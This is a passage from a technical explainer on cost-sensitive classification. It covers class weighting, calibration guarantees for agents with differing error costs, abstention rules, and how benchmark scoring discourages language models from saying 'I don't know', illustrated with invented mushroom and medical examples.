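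With three classes and starting counts of 0.1, 0.9 and 2, a network with no evidence gives the classes probabilities of 3%, 30% and 67%. With 27 units of evidence for the first class, its probability rises to 27.1/30, or 90%. The costs therefore affect the label mainly when the network has little evidence.

One test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The researchers invented a cost matrix in which reading a digit as too low cost the difference between the two digits, and reading it as too high cost the square of that difference. Mistaking a 7 for a 1 therefore cost 6, and mistaking a 1 for a 7 cost 36. Another test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Confusing two kinds of animal or two kinds of vehicle cost 1, calling an animal a vehicle cost 10, and calling a vehicle an animal cost 50.

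| Training method | Average cost, MNIST | Accuracy, MNIST | Average cost, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 11.16 | 99.0% | 5.8 | 73.0% |
| Earlier cost-sensitive method | 5.9 | 99.1% | 4.7 | 73.1% |
| Evidence without costs | 11.0 | 98.8% | 6.1 | 73.6% |
| Evidence with costs | 3.44 | 99.3% | 3.54 | 75.0% |

(The average cost must be per mistake and not per image. No mistake on MNIST costs more than 81, so a network that gets 1% of the images wrong can't have an average cost per image above 0.81.)

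The new method made slightly fewer mistakes, and their average cost was much lower. But none of the other methods in the comparison adjusted for costs after training. Suppose the cross-entropy network gives a digit a 60% chance of being a 7 and a 40% chance of being a 1. The user could apply the cost matrix to those probabilities and see that calling the digit a 7 costs 14.4 on average, while calling it a 1 costs only 3.6. (Calling it a 2 costs even less, 3.4, although the network gives it no chance of being a 2.) Choosing labels this way would have lowered the average cost without any new training, and the results don't show how much of the new method's improvement it would have matched.

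The network, LeNet5, was also a small, old design. Sensoy and colleagues chose it because they wanted to study mistakes, and a better network would make fewer. Each dataset had one fixed cost matrix. An agent for whom reading a digit too *low* is the worse mistake would have to retrain the network with a different matrix.

### Weights that wear off

In larger networks, class weights can stop having any effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of each. The weights ranged from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, networks with a higher weight on dogs labelled more pictures "dog". After 1,000 *epochs*, or passes through the training data, the share of pictures labelled "dog" had no clear relationship to the weights.

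Modern networks are often flexible enough to classify every training example correctly. Weighting the classes forces a model to accept more errors on one class to make fewer on the other, but a network that makes no training errors faces no such tradeoff. Its cross-entropy can still fall, because it can keep making its outputs more extreme.

A simplified case with two examples shows why the weights fade. On some scale, an edible mushroom is at 0 and a poisonous one is at 1. The model puts its boundary at b, and its output rises from 0 to 1 around that point with a steepness k. If the poisonous example has a weight of w and k is large, the loss is lowest when the boundary is at about

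b = 1/2 − ln(w) / (2k)

With a weight of 99, the boundary is at 0.27 when k is 10, at 0.48 when k is 100, and at 0.498 when k is 1,000. Both examples are already on the correct side, so training can always reduce the loss by raising k to make the output steeper. As k rises, the boundary moves towards the halfway point whatever the weight. An earlier proof of a similar result for linear networks inspired Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

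The differently weighted networks also tended to label pictures the same way. For an average test picture, 82% of them agreed on the label, compared with 78% of networks with identical weights but different random starting points. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first combines nine networks for each weight by majority vote, which removes some of the randomness. Flipping 5% of the training labels, so that no rule could separate the classes perfectly, didn't restore the effect of the weights, because the networks could still fit the wrong labels.

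*L2 regularisation*, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect. In the example with two mushrooms, it would stop k from growing. But the boundary would then depend on the strength of the penalty as well as on the weight, and developers don't choose that penalty to represent anyone's costs. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also preserved some of the effect, though Byrd and Lipton could not establish why. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not preserve any of the effect.

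Leaving out examples from one class did change the networks' labels. In theory, weighting and resampling do the same thing, but for these networks only resampling had a lasting effect.

Most developers stop training long before 1,000 epochs. Byrd and Lipton also tested BERT, a language model, on deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, while developers typically train BERT on a new task for three or four. So weights probably do affect many networks in use, but how much depends on when training stopped.

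Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, developed a mathematical theory of why the effect fades. But *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that when training stops after a limited number of steps, weights can still affect how well a network does on new cases. The effect depends partly on the *margin*, the gap between the boundary and the nearest examples, and partly on how well the weights correct for differences between the training data and the cases the network will be used on.

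### Choosing and learning

Even when weights work as intended, they may add little if the agent also considers its costs when it decides. In *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?* (2022), Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues compared cost-sensitive methods on nine real datasets. They found that costs generally depended more on how a model's output was turned into decisions than on the loss used to train the model.

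Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, go further and claim that cost-weighted training can make a model worse even by the standard of its own weighted loss. They are economists, and they describe training as a problem of incentives. A classifier has to *learn* which cases are likely to be positive, and it has to *choose* an output given what it has learned. Class weights push the choice in the right direction, but they also change how much the loss falls when the model learns something new. (The researchers say that a network need not really work in these two steps. The division is a way of analysing it.)

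Suppose half of a group of patients have pneumonia, and a model can't yet tell which ones. It could learn an X-ray feature that splits them into two equal groups, one with an 80% chance of pneumonia and the other with a 20% chance. Without weights, this lowers the expected cross-entropy by 28%. If pneumonia cases have a weight of 99, it lowers the weighted loss by only 15%. The model's outputs for the two groups are then 99.7% and 96%, so the feature changes its predictions very little. With an infinite weight, the best output would be 100% for everyone, and learning any feature would not improve the model's loss.

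Making all the weights larger doesn't solve this, because developers would have to compensate with smaller training steps.

To test the theory, the researchers used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one of 14 conditions or with none. They also used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In most tests, they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other, such as pneumonia because missing it is dangerous. They then compared two ways of training the same network:

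- with weighted cross-entropy;
- with ordinary cross-entropy, after which they multiplied each class's probability by its weight and rescaled the results to add up to 1.

They repeated each training procedure five times and judged both methods by the weighted loss on test images. They also measured decision utility, which adds up the weights of the images that the model labels correctly. These are the averages:

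| Class with the extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, after-training adjustment | Reduction in loss | Rise in decision utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0% |
| Infiltration (hazy areas in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| All conditions, rarer ones weighted more | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 4.0% |
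| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% | 0.9% |

After-training adjustment had a lower average loss than weighted training in all seven tests. In every test except infiltration, its worst run was better than the best run of weighted training. For pneumonia, it was better at every epoch in every run.

Agents care about decisions, though, and the difference in decisions was much smaller. On CIFAR-10, loss fell 27% but decision utility rose only 0.1%, because most of the improved probabilities didn't change any labels. The 5.8% rise for pneumonia is larger, but it is based on very few patients. Only about 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia, so if the share was similar in the test images, only about 55 of them did. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends heavily on single images of a rare class.

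They also picked each run's best epoch by looking at the test images, which a developer can't do with future cases. This makes both methods look better than they would in use, but it can't explain why adjustment was ahead at every epoch.

Without the adjustment, the ordinary network's predictions for pneumonia had a clearly higher weighted loss than those of weighted training. A hospital that uses a network's labels unchanged may therefore do better with weighted training, while one that can adjust the probabilities may do better without it. This might explain why weighting has a good reputation among developers who compared it only with ignoring costs.

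### Is less learning the cause?

The experiments provide evidence that weighted training can do worse, but weaker evidence of why. One difficulty for the incentive theory is that an agent with a cost ratio of 99 has a decision threshold of 1%, so it should treat patients with a 20% chance of pneumonia the same way as those with an 80% chance. It therefore gains nothing when the model learns to separate them.

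That agent needs a model that can distinguish between patients whose risk is close to 1%. Suppose a new feature splits a group with a 1% chance of pneumonia into two equal halves, with chances of 0.1% and 1.9%. This lowers the weighted loss by 21% and the ordinary loss by only 9%, so the weights strengthen the incentive to learn the distinctions this agent needs. Autor and colleagues note that weighting can increase the value of learning at extreme probabilities, and that weighted training could therefore be better where the early learning is very easy. Their theory can still be right if a network has to learn the broad differences between sick and healthy lungs before it can learn the fine ones, but the experiments didn't test whether it does.

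Noise is another possible cause. Giving 99 times the weight to the 0.3% of training images with pneumonia reduces the effective number of examples from about 64,000 to roughly 3,500. A network trained on so few effective examples could easily be worse, whatever its incentives. The researchers consider a related statistical explanation, that unweighted estimates are more precise. They reject it because, if it were true, unweighted training would have beaten weighted training even without adjusting the predictions. This doesn't seem decisive, since unadjusted predictions leave out the costs and would have a high weighted loss however precisely the network had learned.

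The fading effect of weights that Byrd and Lipton describe is probably not the cause. If the weights had lost their effect, weighted training would have done about as badly as the unadjusted network, but it did clearly better. The best results also came within the first ten epochs.

Weighting may do little harm when there are only two classes. In earlier work on a yes/no version of the pneumonia task, three of the same researchers found a statistically significant but economically small effect. They suggest that the problem grows with the number of classes. The results in the table fit this only loosely, since the reduction in loss was larger on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, although the two tests also gave the extra weight to different things.

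### What would reconcile the results

Differences between the models used explain much of the conflict. Dmochowski and colleagues found savings from cost-weighted training with linear models and plenty of data. Autor and colleagues found losses with large networks pretrained on other images. A linear model may have to give up accuracy in one place to gain it in another, so it helps to give more weight to the errors that matter most. A large network has to make this trade-off much less, and the cost weights may mostly add noise.

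This explanation doesn't account for the large savings Sensoy and colleagues found with LeNet5, which is far more flexible than a linear model. They didn't compare their method with after-training adjustment, so their savings don't contradict the results for chest X-rays. Kang and Mussmann got inconsistent results from training on case-by-case costs, which fits the idea that including costs in the loss helps only some models on some tasks.

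A direct test would train a range of models on the same data, from linear ones to large networks, with and without cost weights and for several cost ratios, then recalibrate both the weighted and unweighted models as well as possible. *Misaligned by Design* instead compares the weighted network's raw outputs with the ordinary network's outputs after a fixed formula is applied. A network can have a high loss because it has learned too little or because its outputs are systematically too high or too low, and recalibration can correct only the second problem. If recalibrating both networks removed the difference between them, weighted training would not have harmed learning. The test should also use separate data to decide when to stop training, and measure the agent's actual costs as well as the loss.

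Until someone does this, a developer with a flexible model and reliable probabilities has good reason to train without weights and adjust for costs afterwards. With a simple model, trying both on held-out data makes sense, since each has performed better on some datasets.

### Taking the costs out again

Agents with other costs can sometimes still use a model with costs built in. If the developer used class weights, anyone who knows them can divide each class's output by its weight and rescale the results to sum to 1. For example, if two classes have weights of 99 and 1, an output of 96% for the first becomes a probability of about 20%. This gives the true probability only if the network fitted the weighted loss well, which is uncertain when the class weights have lost some of their effect on the network.

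Class weights can't express every cost matrix, because they depend only on the true class. Like ordinary log loss, a class-weighted loss doesn't depend on whether a model mistakes a death cap for a destroying angel or for a field mushroom. Autor and colleagues describe a more general loss that takes the wrong answer into account by adding up the cross-entropy for every possible answer, weighted by how useful that answer would be.

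Suppose that when a mushroom is deadly, a forager gets a utility of 1 from either "death cap" or "destroying angel" and 0 from "field mushroom". If a model classifying a death cap gives 30% to death cap, 69% to destroying angel and 1% to field mushroom, the general loss is −ln 0.30 − ln 0.69, or about 1.58. If it instead gives 1% to destroying angel and 69% to field mushroom, the loss is −ln 0.30 − ln 0.01, or about 5.81.

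But that loss can destroy information. If a mushroom is certainly a death cap, the best output under the forager's utilities is 50% for death cap and 50% for destroying angel, because both names are equally useful to him. The best output is the same if the mushroom is certainly a destroying angel. The photographer wants the correct species in her catalogue and can't recover it from those numbers. She would need a model trained with her own utilities or with no agent's utilities at all.

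## Giving agents probabilities instead of labels

A developer can also train a model without using any agent's error costs, report its probabilities and leave the decisions to the agents. If the mushroom app showed "3% chance of being poisonous" instead of "edible", the photographer, the forager and the toxin laboratory could each apply their own threshold, and nobody would have to merge their costs. ECMWF's ensemble forecasts helped more users than a single yes-or-no forecast because those users could also apply their own thresholds.

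Real models don't output the true probability of every case. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) explains that a weaker property, calibration, is enough for the people who build a model to work separately from the people who use it. Forecasts are calibrated if, among the cases given a probability q, a share q turn out to be positive.

### Why an agent can trust a calibrated forecast

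Suppose a false positive costs an agent a, a false negative costs it b, and correct decisions cost nothing, so its threshold is a/(a + b). The agent sees only the forecast. Consider the n cases with a forecast of q. Because the forecasts are calibrated, q × n of these cases are positive and the rest are negative, but the agent can't tell which are which. It has these options:

- treat them all as positive, at a cost of (1 − q) × n × a;
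- treat them all as negative, at a cost of q × n × b;
- pick some at random to treat as positive, at an average cost somewhere between the other two.

The first option has the lowest cost when (1 − q) × a is less than q × b, or equivalently when q is greater than a/(a + b). So the agent's usual threshold picks the lowest-cost option for these n cases. The same is true for every other value of q, and the agent's total cost is the sum over all the values, so no other rule based on the forecast alone can have a lower total cost.

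The proof works for any a and b, so it covers every agent. It also extends to more classes and more actions, because among the cases given the same forecast, each class occurs as often as forecast. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) therefore calls calibrated predictions trustworthy, meaning that an agent can safely act as if they were correct, even though they may be wrong about individual cases.

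*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls this guarantee "no regrets" and pairs it with another, "no surprises", which means that an agent's losses match what the forecasts led it to expect. If an agent treats 1,000 mushrooms as edible when each has a 2% forecast of being poisonous, it expects 20 misses and gets 20. The second guarantee helps a hospital that has to budget for its mistakes but often never learns what happened to its patients.

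### Who pays for miscalibration

When forecasts are miscalibrated, some agents lose a lot and others lose nothing. Suppose 6% of the mushrooms forecast to have a 2% chance of being poisonous are actually poisonous.

| | Threshold 0.001 | Threshold 0.04 | Threshold 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a false positive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of a false negative | 999 | 24 | 1 |
| Choice at a forecast of 2% | treat as poisonous | treat as edible | treat as edible |
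| Average cost the agent expects | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Average cost it actually pays | 0.94 | 1.44 | 0.06 |
| Average cost of the best choice | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Loss from miscalibration | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The agent with a threshold of 0.04 eats mushrooms it should have left, and loses 0.50 units on each one. The other two would have made the same choice if the app had shown 6%, but the agent with a threshold of 0.5 loses three times what it expected.

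An agent loses from a miscalibrated forecast only if its threshold lies between the forecast and the true frequency. The loss per case is then the distance from the threshold to the true frequency times the sum of the agent's two error costs, which here is 0.02 × 25 = 0.5. An agent's threshold could fall inside any gap between forecast and frequency, however small, so only perfectly calibrated forecasts are safe for every agent.

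Researchers usually summarise miscalibration by the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between the forecasts and the true frequencies. The ECE can be high even when an agent loses nothing by using the forecasts. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example in which half the forecasts give a 40% chance of rain and half give 60%, but it rains on 20% of the 40% days and 80% of the 60% days. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50% makes the same choices as they would with corrected forecasts. Someone with a threshold of 30% would wrongly take an umbrella on all the 40% days, when the true chance of rain is 20%.

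### Guarantees for unknown agents

Perfect calibration is unrealistic, so researchers have looked for approximate guarantees that hold for agents whose costs the developer doesn't know. The four main guarantees differ in what they compare the agent's result with. In the table, ε is the average shortfall that a guarantee allows, d measures how varied the comparison models are, and T is the number of forecasts made so far.

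| Guarantee | The agent does nearly as well as with | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision calibration | any decision rule that would suit some agent with the same number of actions | examples polynomial in the number of classes, the number of actions and 1/ε |
| Omniprediction | the best model in a chosen class, picked to suit the agent's own costs | about d/ε² examples with the latest methods |
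| U-calibration | the base rate, used as the forecast every time | average shortfall of about 1/√T after T forecasts |
| Low calibration decision loss | any other rule based on the forecast alone | average shortfall of about (log T)/√T after T forecasts |

The last two come from a setting in which a forecaster predicts the chance of rain each day and then sees whether it rains. The setting assumes nothing about the weather, and even allows an opponent who knows the forecaster's method to choose it. A fixed rule would fail against this opponent, who could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. So the forecaster has to choose its predictions partly at random.

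In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) begin by showing that a forecaster can score well on one proper loss and still serve some agents badly. Suppose it rains on half of 100 days. A forecaster says either 0% or 100% each day and is right 80% of the time, on wet and dry days alike. Its Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every day. Suppose an agent loses 9 units by getting caught in the rain and 1 by carrying an umbrella for nothing. If it follows the forecaster, it gets caught in the rain ten times and carries the umbrella for nothing ten times, losing 100 units. With a forecast of 50% every day, it would always carry the umbrella and lose only 50. The researchers prove that the same kind of failure is possible for any bounded proper loss.

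U-calibration measures the largest regret that any agent with bounded utility could have, compared with acting on the base rate for the whole period. Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm, ForecastHedge, keeps this small. On the first day it forecasts 50%. After n days, when it has rained on a share m of them, it draws its next forecast at random so that the chance of a forecast at or below v is

1 / (1 + e^(−2n(v − m)/√T))

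If T is 10,000 days and it rained on 30% of the first 2,500, the next forecast has about an 85% chance of falling between 25% and 35%. The forecasts cluster more tightly around the average as n grows.

The formula comes from Hedge, a standard algorithm for an agent that repeatedly chooses between actions. Hedge favours the actions that would have done best so far, and its average result comes close to that of the best fixed action. ForecastHedge chooses its random forecasts so that an agent with threshold v acts exactly as often as it would if it ran Hedge with its own costs. This holds for every v at once, so ForecastHedge doesn't need any agent's costs. The method also covers agents with more than two actions, because no agent's regret can be more than twice that of the worst-off agent with a simple threshold.

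ForecastHedge doesn't use weather maps, though. It can guarantee every agent a result about as good as acting on the base rate because that benchmark is easy to match.

Hu and Wu's stricter measure, *calibration decision loss* (CDL), is the most that any agent with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain from replacing each forecast with the actual frequency of the event when that forecast was given. Suppose it never rains when the forecast is 25% and always rains when it is 75%, and the two forecasts are equally common. An agent with a threshold of 20% carries an umbrella every day, just as it would with the base rate of 50%. No agent does worse than with the base rate, so the U-calibration error is zero. But the CDL is positive, because corrected forecasts of 0% and 100% would spare this agent every false alarm.

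CDL is never more than twice the ECE and never less than the ECE squared, so it is zero only for perfectly calibrated forecasts. Hu and Wu found an algorithm that makes CDL shrink roughly as (log T)/√T, where T is the number of forecasts, which is faster than any method can shrink the ECE. This advantage is mainly theoretical, because the best known methods already shrink the ECE at roughly 1/T^(1/3) and, ignoring constants, (log T)/√T is smaller than that only after about 24 million forecasts.

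### Recalibrating a model step by step

Most classifiers learn from a fixed set of examples instead of a daily stream. With many classes, full calibration then takes far too much data, because a model of 100 species may never give the same list of 100 probabilities twice. A common weaker check, *confidence calibration*, tests only the probability of the model's top class. If an app gives its top answer a probability of 80%, that answer should be right 80% of the time. But a forager also needs to know how much of the other 20% belongs to deadly species.

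*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) shows that confidence calibration is enough for agents who choose between naming a class and saying "I don't know". For other agents, the paper proposes *decision calibration*, which covers every agent with a given number of actions, such as two. It requires that the average loss each agent calculates from the forecasts equal its actual average loss, both under its own decision rule and under the rules of all the other agents.

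An agent's rule sorts the cases into groups, one for each action. With two classes and two actions, the groups are the cases above and below a threshold. Decision calibration then means that, for every threshold, the average forecast in each group matches the share of positives in it. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm takes a trained model and repeats these steps on fresh labelled data:

1. Find the way of grouping the cases that has the largest total gap between forecasts and outcomes.
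2. If that gap is within the tolerance, stop.
3. Otherwise, calculate how far the average forecast in each group is from the share of positives.
4. Add that difference to every forecast in the group, keep the results between 0 and 1, and go back to the first step.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 mushrooms and a tolerance of 0.02.

| Original forecast | Mushrooms | Poisonous | New forecast |
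| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 500 | 30 (6%) | 5.25% |
| 10% | 300 | 36 (12%) | 13.25% |
| 50% | 200 | 70 (35%) | 35% |

The worst threshold lies between 10% and 50%. Below it, the forecasts imply 40 poisonous mushrooms but there are 66, so the algorithm adds 26/800, or 3.25 percentage points, to each forecast. Above it, the forecasts imply 100 but there are 70, so the algorithm subtracts 15 points from each forecast. The remaining gaps are within the tolerance, so the algorithm stops.

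The new forecasts are still slightly off for the first two rows, but they are much better for agents. The agent with a threshold of 0.04 used to lose 0.50 units on each of the 500 mushrooms in the first row, and it now leaves them alone.

Each round lowers the squared error of the forecasts, so the process must end. Zhao and colleagues prove that it takes at most about K/ε² rounds for agents with K actions. The first step is hard when there are many classes, so in practice they search with a smoothed version of the groups.

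They tested the method on photographs of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses, using a network that was right about 90% of the time. In one test, a hospital chose whether to treat a patient. Its actual loss was generally much greater than the loss it would have expected from the network's probabilities, but after recalibration the two almost matched. They then generated 500 random loss functions for agents with three actions. Recalibration took about five rounds and clearly reduced the gap between expected and actual losses, but the losses themselves fell only slightly. So the hospital would mostly have benefited by predicting its losses more accurately. The method also helped on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, but it helped less and was more likely to overfit.

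The stronger guarantee, a low CDL, is hard to check from a fixed set of examples. A model might give every mushroom a different probability, such as 3.017% or 3.018%, and one mushroom provides almost no evidence about the frequency behind its forecast. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* proves that no finite number of examples is enough to estimate CDL in general. Estimation becomes possible if we compare the forecasts only with corrections that keep them in the same order.

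This supports *isotonic regression*, a method developers already use. It sorts the cases by forecast and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower forecast has the higher frequency of positives. If mushrooms forecast at 2% are poisonous 4% of the time, and an equal number forecast at 3% are poisonous 2% of the time, both get a new forecast of 3%. The 2025 paper proves that, with enough data, the new forecasts are nearly as good for every agent as the best order-preserving correction for that agent.

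### Competing with a model made for one agent

Recalibration can't separate cases to which a model gives the same score. In the earlier example from *Omnipredictors*, an agent with a threshold of 0.25 would therefore have done better with a linear model trained for its own costs.

An *omnipredictor* is a single model that removes this disadvantage. The developer chooses a class of comparison models, such as linear ones, and the omnipredictor's forecasts must let each agent do nearly as well as it would with the comparison model that best suits its error costs. The omnipredictor usually can't belong to the comparison class, because the best model in that class is different for each agent.

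Gopalan and colleagues showed how to build one in 2021 using *multicalibration*, which researchers had developed to prevent unfair predictions for particular groups of people. In their version, an algorithm sorts the cases into groups and uses each group's share of positives as the forecast for every case in it. It keeps splitting the groups until no comparison model helps much to tell positives from negatives within them, meaning that the covariance between any comparison model's output and the true class, averaged over the groups, is at most a small number α.

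To see why this works, take all the mushrooms with a forecast of 3%, and suppose a comparison model labels some of them poisonous. If the covariance is zero, the model gives that label to the same share of the poisonous and the edible ones, say 40% of each, so it does no better than picking at random. As in the proof for calibrated forecasts, picking at random can't do better than treating them all as poisonous or treating them all as edible, whichever is better for the agent, and the agent's threshold already selects that option.

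When α isn't zero, an agent may lose up to 2 × α × B more than with the comparison model, where B is the larger of its two error costs. For the forager, B is 1,000, so α must be 0.0005 or less to guarantee that he loses at most one extra unit, the value of a meal. The other guarantees have the same weakness because they assume that payoffs stay within a fixed range. A shortfall of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 10 units per case for an agent whose payoffs span 1,000 units.

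The first methods also needed a lot of data. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, show that multicalibration is a harder problem than omniprediction, so methods that rely on it use more data than necessary. Their own method covers every agent with bounded utility. Apart from logarithmic factors, its error shrinks as fast as that of the best method for a single agent's loss, so serving all these agents takes little more data than serving one. In their tests on simulated data and sales forecasts, the older approach did worse, as the theory predicts.

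Another recent problem was that the most efficient methods produced models that choose their forecasts partly at random. Two identical patients could then get different forecasts, which also makes the model hard to audit. Making each random choice once and reusing it can ruin calibration, as Noarov and Roth (2026) show with an example in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*. Suppose an app is used on only two mushroom species, equally often, and one is always edible and the other always poisonous. For the edible species, the app shows a 1/3 chance of being poisonous two-thirds of the time and a 2/3 chance otherwise, and for the poisonous species it does the reverse. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since a third of the mushrooms with a forecast of 1/3 are poisonous, as are two-thirds of those with a forecast of 2/3. But if the app always shows 1/3 for one species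 and 2/3 for the other, both forecasts are wrong by at least a third.

Repeated inputs cause the difficulty. Noarov and Roth's algorithm uses the data to calculate a range for the true probability of each input, which is narrow for frequent inputs and wide for rare ones. The random forecasts must stay close to this range, so fixing the coin tosses does little harm. The table shows how the number of examples grows, with the last column calculated for an error of 0.05.

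| Goal, without random forecasts | Examples needed grow like | At ε = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omniprediction, an earlier method | 1/ε¹⁰ | about 10 trillion |
| Omniprediction, Noarov and Roth | 1/ε² | 400 |
| Multicalibration, an earlier method | 1/ε⁶ | 64 million |
| Multicalibration, Noarov and Roth | 1/ε³ | 8,000 |

These figures leave out constants, logarithms and the complexity of the comparison class, so a developer would need more than 400 examples. But the change since 2021 is large. Gibbs and Tibshirani had already reached the 1/ε² rate for proper losses without random forecasts, and Noarov and Roth extend that result to other losses.

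### Calibrated but useless

A forecast can be calibrated without containing any information about the individual case, as Simeone points out. Gibbs and Tibshirani suggest that a language model could report the probability that its answer contains an error, so that users can decide whether to check it. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers contain errors, and it reports 10% every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but a user who can check only some of the answers can't use these probabilities to choose which ones.

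This chatbot also satisfies decision calibration and U-calibration, and its CDL is zero. Omniprediction would rule it out only if some model in the comparison class could pick out the bad answers, so the guarantee is weak if the developer chooses a weak comparison class.

Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that comparing the model with every possible model instead is about as hard as learning the true probability of every case. If each case has ten measurements and the true probability varies smoothly with them, the error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/12) with n examples. At that rate, a developer would need about 4,000 times as much data to halve the error.

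The guarantees also hold only on average over all cases. Suppose an app gives 1,000 mushrooms a forecast of 2%, and 20 of them are poisonous, matching the forecast, but 15 of those 20 are among the 250 mushrooms from beech woods. A forager who picks only in beech woods faces a risk of 6%, so with costs of 1 and 24 he again loses 0.50 units per mushroom by trusting the app. The proof that no other rule does better applies only to rules based on the forecast alone, and this forager also knows where he is picking. Multicalibration would protect him if the developer had included beech woods among the groups.

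### Two good models that disagree

*Reconciling Model Multiplicity* discusses how two equally accurate models can recommend different actions to the same agent. Suppose there are 1,600 mushrooms and two warning signs, a red cap and a ring on the stem.

| | Mushrooms | Poisonous | Forecast from the cap | Forecast from the ring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both signs | 400 | 36 (9%) | 6% | 6% |
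| Red cap only | 400 | 12 (3%) | 6% | 2% |
| Ring only | 400 | 12 (3%) | 2% | 6% |
| Neither sign | 400 | 4 (1%) | 2% | 2% |

One model looks only at the cap and the other only at the ring. Both are calibrated and score the same on every proper loss. An agent with a threshold of 0.04 would act differently on half of the mushrooms depending on which model it used. Agents with thresholds of 0.001 and 0.5 would take the same action with either model.

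The agent in the middle loses 1,136 units in total with either model, but the choice of model changes which mushrooms it eats. If the mushrooms were patients, 800 of them would get a different decision depending on which model the hospital bought.

When only one model gives a warning, the true risk is 3%, so the agent should treat the mushroom as edible. If it rejected only the mushrooms with two warnings, its total loss would fall to 1,036. An agent with both forecasts can therefore do better than with either one alone, even though each is calibrated.

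### When conditions change or costs are wrong

A model can lose its calibration when the base rate changes, as in the clinic's second town. If a wet autumn triples the odds that a mushroom is poisonous, a forecast of 2% should become about 5.8%. A model that keeps showing 2% will harm agents whose thresholds lie between 2% and 5.8%, while other agents may not notice the change.

The daily forecasting methods are more robust because they assume nothing about how outcomes arise. But they need data on the outcome after each forecast, and a mushroom app rarely receives data on whether the mushroom was poisonous. They also guarantee good performance only on average over the whole period, so their forecasts can be poor for a while just after a change.

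An agent given perfect probabilities still has to supply its own error costs. Suppose a mushroom has a 6% chance of being poisonous and the app shows 6%. The agent would lose 1 unit by rejecting a safe mushroom and 24 by eating a poisonous one, but it has never been poisoned and thinks it would lose only 9 by eating one. It therefore uses a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.04 and eats the mushroom. Its expected loss is 1.44 units instead of 0.94. This extra loss of 0.50 is the same as when the forecast was wrong and the agent knew its own costs.

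## Setting costs at the time of use

An app that shows probabilities leaves the decision to its user. A chatbot often can't, because it has to either answer or decline. Its developer can still train a single model whose behaviour depends on costs that someone sets when the model is used.

### When to say "I don't know"

Suppose a forager loses 1 unit by throwing away an edible mushroom and 24 by eating a poisonous one. He can also *abstain*, which here means taking the mushroom to an expert and losing 0.5 units' worth of time. If the probability of poison is p, his options have these expected costs:

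- treating the mushroom as poisonous costs 1 − p;
- treating it as edible costs 24p;
- asking the expert costs 0.5.

Asking is better than eating when 24p is more than 0.5, so when p is above 1/48, or about 0.02. It is better than throwing the mushroom away when 1 − p is more than 0.5, so when p is below 0.5. The forager should therefore abstain between about 0.02 and 0.5. If a false positive costs a, a false negative costs b and abstaining costs d, the range is

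d/b < p < 1 − d/a

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who studied machines for reading printed characters in the 1950s. Abstaining saves the forager the most at his ordinary threshold of 0.04, where either label has an expected cost of 0.96. If asking the expert costs more than that, the forager should never ask.

The range of probabilities over which an agent should abstain depends on the agent, just as the threshold does. If abstaining costs 0.5 units, a photographer who loses 1 unit from either error never gains by abstaining, while a forager who would lose 1,000 units from eating a poisonous mushroom should abstain once the probability that it is poisonous reaches 0.0005. A developer who programs an app to answer "not sure" within one fixed range is again choosing costs for everyone.

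The cost of abstaining also depends on what happens next. If the forager throws away every mushroom the app doesn't classify, "not sure" has the same cost for him as "poisonous", so the third option is of no use to him.

### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests give language models no reason to abstain. A model that gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know" can only gain by guessing. Guessing a stranger's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining earns none. The researchers asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

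They propose that each question should come with a confidence target, t. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

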